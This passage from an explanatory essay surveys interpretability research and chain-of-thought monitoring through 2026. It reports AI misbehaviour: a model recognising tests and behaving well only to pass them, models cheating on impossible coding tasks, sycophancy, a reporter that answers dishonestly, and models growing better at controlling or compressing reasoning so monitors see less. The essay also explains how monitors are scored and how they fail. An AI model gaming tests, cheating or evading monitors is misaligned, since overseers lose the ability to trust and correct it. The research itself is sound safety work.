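where λ sets how much sparsity counts. In the example, the activations (1, 0) could come from a car at strength 1. They could also come from a car at strength 2 with cat and grief at strength 1 each, because 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the car alone has a total strength of 1 and the mixture has a total of 4, so training favours the car.

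With real models, the rebuilding was far from perfect, and the readable units missed much of what the model could do. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the effect of replacing the activations at a single layer of a language model with the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

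### DeepMind changes its aim

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first the team tried to improve scores for how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed a model's internal activations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admitted that he had learned little in the first half of 2024 because nobody knew what a better score was good for.

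The team learned more when it tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from their readable units would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as the fact that models represent which people and places they have information about.

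An episode at Anthropic impressed Nanda more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on one that said it was talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model worked. Although the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of how the model works, this one subtraction partly suppressed its recognition of tests, and it then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

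In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had turned from full reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, though they couldn't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. They now choose a safety problem, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works. Nanda had already said in a July 2025 interview, excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the firm guarantees some people want. He hoped for something more modest, which Wiblin, the interviewer, summed up as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time.

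Some researchers think the team gave up too early. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world within ten years. The team said this kind of objection might well be right, and that some of the field should continue with basic science. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects instead that if researchers must always beat simple methods on a practical measure, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

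The change of aim is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it may seem. A skilled team with access to large models decided that full understanding was a poor use of its time, partly because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon. The decision was about priorities and deadlines, so it doesn't settle whether networks are essentially opaque.

### Are networks "already clean"?

Ten months later, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the evidence for superposition, said he had misread it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in modern networks are readable as they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had previously been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

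His strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, whose final layer originally had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new final layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated concepts. Instead they represented coarser ones. A small network might have one neuron for cars, for example, where a large one had several for different kinds of car. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results, though it covers only one family of image networks.

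Cammarata also went back to the original examples. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. In the one circuit that he and Chris Olah had published as a case of superposition, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

He attributes most of the remaining confusion about language models to what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might not see how detecting one led to detecting the next.

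A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign, called a *neuron pole*, can have its own job. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a small language model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

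He attaches many caveats to the 90 per cent. The figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to steam engines. He gave a number because early readers wanted one, but he calls it a broad pointer. The remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, which leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 that nobody understands.

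### What the measurements found

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Most neurons in such a model belong to groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts.

The researchers first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they set the least active 92.2 per cent of neurons in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, the measure of prediction error, by 2.9 per cent. If the average loss had been 2, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the probability the model typically gave to the correct token would have fallen from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. Bushnaq's point about sparse autoencoders also applies here, since even a small rise in loss can undo a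 lot of training in a model that already predicts well.

They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

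Writing new text is the most impressive of these tests, because nobody can pass it by recognising familiar examples. Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is much easier, and a vague description might be enough. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are polysemantic, and that their descriptions work best where a neuron fires strongly.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests further from home. People want to interpret models mainly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation should predict what happens there. The post suggests trying nonsense text, malicious prompts, and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard: the explanation should tell a person more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

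*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on 28 November, was the most direct challenge. It noted that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model, and it tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which agrees with Goodfire's general picture. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of *dense* models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token.

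| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person reading one neuron description per second would need about four hours to cover the neurons behind a single token in the smallest Gemma model, and more than three days without a break for the largest.

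inneratom-ai also suspects that mixture-of-experts models look cleaner than they are. The router sorts tokens before the neurons see them, so a neuron may seem selective because it only ever receives one kind of token. In two such models, an ordinary clustering method that grouped the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Goodfire had also left out of its count an expert that is always switched on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

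The study undermines the hope that a model uses so few neurons at a time that a person could look at them all. It doesn't contradict the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test next. A neuron can be perfectly readable and still be one of 286,000 that the model needs at that moment.

Two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), largely agreed with Cammarata. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in passages about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in passages about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron seems to do two unrelated jobs, and an automatic description based on that didn't mention John. Across their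 samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

Researchers found that facts are spread across neurons, so they usually have to change many of them before the model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons mostly represent things related to the fact. This is more encouraging than superposition, because a person who finds the neurons can see why they belong together.

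### The objections

The essay reached readers far beyond the usual audience for such work. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Others were much less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

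Potts's objection was fairer in October than it is now. The essay was presented as a working hypothesis, and the November measurements gave people something to check. Goodfire still has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the models in these studies are open, so outsiders can repeat the tests, as inneratom-ai did.

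Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they are percentages of different things. Cammarata counts the neurons that a person can sensibly label. Hilton is estimating how much we understand of how the model works, including how the labelled neurons combine to produce an answer. Similarly, someone with a list of every city resident's occupation would still know very little about how the city gets its food. Neither figure is precise, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure what fraction of a model's workings we understand.

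Neurons are also only one kind of component in a model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that researchers will need several tools, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He thinks the layers of neurons are already fairly tractable, but expects the attention mechanism to need a different method. Cammarata concedes that the essay is not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much depends on combinations of neurons.

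### From readable parts to a comprehensible whole

Even if Cammarata turns out to be entirely right and every neuron in a model has a short, accurate description, that would not mean anyone comprehended the model.

Mathematicians have had a similar experience. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A patient person could follow any one of the checks, but there are too many for anyone to hold in mind. Many mathematicians complained that the proof showed the theorem was true but gave them little idea why.

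A language model is harder to understand in one respect, since its parts affect one another. Among 286,000 active neurons there are about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs presumably interact very little, which is why Tigges and colleagues can trace small circuits. But the interactions that matter are not marked, and a label describing what one neuron does doesn't show which other neurons will cancel its effect.

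People usually deal with such numbers by finding a higher level of description. The circle is one for a clock-arithmetic network, because someone who knows about it no longer has to think about each neuron. The theory that a chat assistant is a character the network has learned to play is an attempt at one for a language model. It predicts some surprising behaviour but doesn't explain how the neurons produce the character. Whether language models have a complete set of such levels is an empirical question that the "already clean" dispute does not settle. Readable neurons would at least give researchers a more reliable place to start looking for them.

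More than one explanation may also fit. Earlier experiments found several different circuits in one network that each reproduced the same behaviour. The simplest case is a network with two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough. One team might isolate the first route, show that it gives all the right answers on its own, and conclude that this is how the network works. Another team might do the same with the second route. Both explanations would pass this test, but each team would be wrong to expect the answers to change if its route were disabled, because the other route would still produce them.

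In that example, the teams could settle the matter by switching off each route in turn. Settling it is harder when an explanation describes something that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis showed activity related to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of points the scanner measures. If each point has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, 10,000 points will produce about ten false alarms.

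Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to explain. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the data could ever single out one explanation as correct, a question they think the field has neglected.

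This is a serious problem for anyone who judges explanations by whether they sound sensible, because labels for neurons often do. It is much less serious when an explanation makes predictions that could easily fail. If a description lets an agent write new text that makes the neuron fire harder than it ever has, that success is unlikely to be an accident. If two explanations always lead to the same predictions about the system's behavior, someone who only wants to predict it can use either one. The choice starts to matter when the system changes, as a self-evolving system constantly does, because further training may affect one supposed mechanism and not the other.

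### Amodei's race

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argued that people could learn to read AI systems in time. He thought recent discoveries had put the field on the right track, and he bet strongly that within five to ten years it would have something like a brain scan for AI, which could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race, and urged companies to assign more researchers to interpretability and governments to give the field more time. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

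Amodei compared the situation to riding a bus that nobody can stop but that people may be able to steer. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* finds this too optimistic, because the passengers currently steer only every few hours, using a fogged-up rear-view mirror and a wheel that isn't properly connected. Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training so that developers can correct a model as it forms.

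The deadline hasn't arrived, and the evidence since the essay is mixed. DeepMind's team gave up on near-complete understanding eight months after Amodei published the essay. This autumn's work on neurons is more encouraging, and if it holds up, researchers will be able to skip the step that sparse autoencoders performed imperfectly. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found a hidden space inside its language models, the J-space, that influences their internal reasoning. In September, Pachocki still wrote that the overall action of these systems evades a full description. Amodei's goal doesn't require one, because someone can find a dangerous tendency in a model without understanding the whole model, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces thought. The goal could therefore be met even if premise 4, in its strictest sense, remained true.

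AI may also help people interpret such a system faster. People could not write millions of neuron descriptions by hand, so Goodfire had agents write them and a model test them. The advances that let a system change faster could also let people's tools keep up with it. But people would not understand the system through an explanation that only another AI can follow. They would need results in a form and amount they could take in, and they would have to trust whatever summarised them.

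Researchers do not yet know how much of a system they would have to reinterpret after each change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their original models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If that is generally true, most of the old neuron labels would still apply after an update, and researchers could concentrate on the neurons that had changed. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned emergent misalignment and others had learned traits subliminally, so the finding covers changes that nobody could have spotted by reading the training data. But it covers only changes to an existing model. If a system trained its successor from random weights, people would have to label the new neurons from scratch.

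## What talking to the system reveals

People can talk to a new model from its first day, before anyone has labelled any of its neurons. Premise 5 is that such conversation does not reveal the mechanism. Whether this is true depends on which kind of output a person reads. A model can give answers about the world, such as the sum of two numbers, and can explain its own conduct when someone asks how it reached an answer. Many models also write a chain of thought before they answer.

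A system's answers to questions about the world show what it can do and rule out any mechanism that could not have produced them. Many possible mechanisms may remain, as they did for Turing's sixteen-figure program. The system's explanation of how it reached an answer could reveal much more, but only if the system has some access to its own workings and describes them accurately. A chain of thought can be informative even if it isn't an accurate description, because it is part of how the model produces its answer. The model's earlier words become input for what it writes next, so they can affect the answer.

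### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sum 36 + 59. To trace how it reached the answer, they replaced part of the network with a more readable substitute, similar to a sparse autoencoder.

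The trace showed two paths running in parallel. One used rough values of the two numbers to estimate a sum of about 92. The other used only the last digits and a learned rule that 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. A later stage combined the two results to give the model's answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to make 9, which is the schoolbook method.

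The model learned to add because training corrected its wrong sums, and it learned to explain addition by predicting text in which people explain it. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the model's own method, so the model accurately described how people add instead of what it had just done.

The trace has limits too. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute model it relies on can behave differently from the original. The schoolbook account would have been roughly true if the model had written out its working, because the carrying would then have taken place in the written digits.

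A model's mistakes may give a questioner some information about how it calculates, even when its own explanation is wrong. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85. A rough estimate that was too high, such as 101, would lead to 105, an unlikely mistake for anyone using the schoolbook method. Psychologists study people's mental arithmetic in much the same way.

### People misreport their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collects many examples of people doing the same thing. In one study, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked passers-by which was the best quality. Only 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left, while 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often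 explain their own behaviour with the same everyday theories an onlooker would use.

A wrong explanation is therefore not evidence that a mind is alien. But when a person explains themselves badly, listeners can still use what they have in common with that person to understand them, and they have much less in common with a neural network.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

To test whether a model can report on its own state, researchers need to know that state without asking the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey did this by putting a known state into the model. For example, he recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters and on the same text in ordinary type. He then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

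At the best depth and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. In the successful trials, it reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own text.

In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answers seem to have drawn on its earlier internal state, even when the reason it gave was made up.

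In later experiments, this ability proved fragile, but training improved it. Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20 per cent from a much smaller Llama model with 8 billion weights, but its performance collapsed when they changed the form of the question. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70 per cent accuracy compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to report injections. Its success rate on concepts not used in training rose from 0.4 per cent to 85 per cent.

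These results contradict the strongest version of premise 5, in which a model's reports about itself have no connection with what goes on inside it. But they don't help much in practice, because a person can't tell whether a given report is accurate. Noticing a planted concept is also a much simpler task for a model than explaining how it added 36 and 59. Nobody has shown that training a model to report planted concepts also makes it more accurate about why it gave someone bad advice.

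### Answers that nobody can check

Even a system's plain answers about the world become doubtful once it knows more than the people questioning it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. To predict what the vault's camera will show, the AI has learned a great deal about what happens inside. Its owners want to use that knowledge, so they train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the AI's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they know the answer.

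Training could produce a *direct translator*, which answers based on what the AI knows about the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which answers based on what a person watching the screen would believe.

| What happened | What the screen shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Someone visibly removed it | An empty stand | No | No |
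| It has gone, but the picture is false | A diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters give the same answers in those cases. If a case like the third got into the training data, the owners would label it "yes" because they would believe that was correct. Training would then penalize the direct translator for answering correctly. Better cameras and more careful inspection would let the owners label more cases correctly, but the two reporters would still agree on every case the owners could check.

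Whether training produces a translator or a simulator may depend on which is simpler to learn. A translator has to turn the AI's concepts into human ones, while a simulator needs only a good model of human judgement. If the AI's concept of the diamond is close to the human one, translating should be easy. If its concepts are very different, the simulator could be simpler to learn, so the problem is worst for an AI that is alien in the sense of premise 3.

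Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. For each of many proposals, they tried to describe a network that would defeat it. Their argument shows that good answers on checkable questions don't guarantee honest answers on the rest, but not that training would usually produce a simulator.

Some experimental evidence is more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. The best classifier recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train it. The models still represented the right answer while giving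 the wrong one. However, unlike the vault's owners, the researchers already knew the answers to all their questions.

Ordinary chat assistants have a milder form of the problem. When people score a model's answers, an answer can earn a high score because it is true or because it agrees with what the scorer already believes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Why the chain of thought looked informative

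A chain of thought partly gets around these difficulties, because people can read it instead of relying on the model's later account of itself. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the notes people make when working through a hard mathematics problem. A network's *depth* limits how much computation it can do before it produces the next token. To go further, the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in and continues.

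On a hard enough problem, the model needs its chain of thought, and anyone who can read it can see some of the reasoning that led to the answer. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave this as one of two reasons for optimism in his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025). The other was that models struggled to keep information out of their chains of thought even when told to.

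Pachocki also argues that if training scores only the outcome of the reasoning, it doesn't directly reward hiding anything in the chain of thought. For this reason, OpenAI tries not to grade the reasoning itself. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, including Pachocki, called readable reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

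A model's chain of thought has never been a complete record of its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. However, a model can follow a hint without writing out its reasoning. The case for reading chains of thought is stronger for problems that the model can't solve without them.

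### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures *monitorability*, which it defines as how accurately a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict a specified property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. This is a more modest goal than a faithful record of everything that happened in the network, which an observer doesn't need for many purposes.

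Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor. If a model reasons accurately in French, a monitor that can't read French still can't monitor it.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of real cases it flags) × (share of other cases it clears).

A monitor that flags 80 of 100 runs with cheating and clears 95 of 100 honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because if only one run in a hundred involved cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate. It would catch no cheating, so it would score zero on this measure.

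The harder problem is finding cases where the researchers know the truth. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, they change one thing, such as adding a hint, and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. The monitor then has to find evidence that the hint influenced the reasoning. The researchers tell the monitor that there was a hint in both conditions, so that it can't simply repeat what it was told.
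- A process test uses a problem with very few possible solutions. If every correct solution needs one of a handful of theorems, a correct answer should come with signs of one of them in the chain of thought.
- An outcome test uses something that the researchers can establish from the result. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes all the tests, the model must have cheated. In one such run, the model had described a step in its chain of thought as "arguably cheating".

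OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (18 December 2025) reports on 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought generally revealed more. But monitorability was very low in one test of whether a model's reasoning showed a tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

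Monitorability did not noticeably fall during two large reinforcement learning runs, and it rose in the early steps. Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of 100, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and any slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

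The researchers also asked models follow-up questions about their conduct, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved monitorability, but mostly because the models wrote a new chain of thought before replying. Monitors that saw only the reply gained less. In this fairly direct comparison, chain of thought was more useful to monitors than self-explanation. OpenAI concluded that the models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user".

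### The decline during 2026

The evidence still looked reassuring in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI calls this ability *controllability*. A chain of thought is less trustworthy as evidence if the model can control it. The leading models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, and often kept failing after noting that they were doing so.

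By September, Pachocki was describing OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought as "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

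GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, showed all this in a single model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid a second line of reasoning in its readable text. Astra is still better aligned than Sol, so a model can behave better on the whole while becoming harder to monitor.

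The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results:

| AISI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in mathematics without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples that obeyed an instruction about the chain of thought | 48% | 93% |

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to complete it. Without writing anything down first, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. This time horizon is more than eight times Sol's, although AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Controllability fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning, as it had in earlier models.

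AISI could generally understand what Astra did write. The reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, though a reader who knew the context would probably understand some of them. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about how well it can be monitored overall.

How much of a model's reasoning people can read also depends on who they are. OpenAI's staff can see the raw chain of thought, while outside users get summaries. In AISI's long cybersecurity exercises, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

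Researchers disagree about what caused the drop. Hashim describes a report in The Information that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, which lets a model do more thinking before it writes anything. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if this was true it "may be the single worst development" in AI safety so far. Pachocki did not deny it, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI was confident that the decline was not caused by architectural changes, and was instead associated with Astra's greater ability to do tasks without verbalising them.

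That does not explain where the greater ability came from. OpenAI studied the question more generally in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does lower *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

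The finding about reinforcement learning is a little surprising, because one small model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning in the March study. The effect may depend on the model and the kind of training. OpenAI also calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without notes may still make them, as a person who is good at mental arithmetic may still use a pencil.

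The November study also bears on self-evolution, because a system that trains on text from earlier models may become better at controlling what its reasoning looks like, even if nobody intended this and the system has no goal of hiding anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, in a pretrained model is associated with a greater ability to work without written reasoning after later training. The effect of perplexity may be harder to avoid, since the aim of pretraining is to predict text well. draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship between perplexity and this ability for its own models.

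The trend seems to extend beyond one company's tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. It drew on AISI's own pre-release tests of models and on other people's findings.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The reward is based on *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, a chain of thought that makes the answer certain provides one bit of information, the maximum. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so it gives the model no direct reason to learn what a monitor will accept.

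The researchers tried the method on three test models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor in different ways, and it helped all three. It may do less for a model that barely needs a chain of thought. A few words could also predict an answer perfectly without showing how the network reached it.

Grading the chain of thought for good conduct is riskier, because a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear drop in monitorability afterwards, but still expects that enough of this grading would cause one.

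Premise 5 is therefore partly a claim about timing. In 2025, reading a leading model's chain of thought revealed a good deal about how it approached hard problems, although R1-Zero had already shown that such text could become hard to read. A year later, reading the chain of thought revealed less, and the likely causes include many of the changes that make models better.

### Learning a model's concepts by talking to it

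Most of these studies treat the model as something to watch or question. Been Kim, who worked on the chess experiment with grandmasters, thinks a model could also teach. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should actively help people understand it over a long conversation. The model would keep track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and choose its next explanation to suit.

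The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, but they couldn't ask it anything. Kim and colleagues imagine a version based on a language model that could discuss a new chess idea with the player. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, the system could set puzzles just beyond their current ability and answer questions as they worked. It could also coin a name for the idea.

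A related method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary for a concept that ordinary words don't quite capture. For instance, the word might stand for what the model treats as a good answer, which may differ from what a person would call good. People and the model can then use the word in conversation.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour and that the method depends on the model's cooperation. They consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive, where they recommend methods that examine the network directly. The method is also hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies are part of it and no two learners will have the same conversation.

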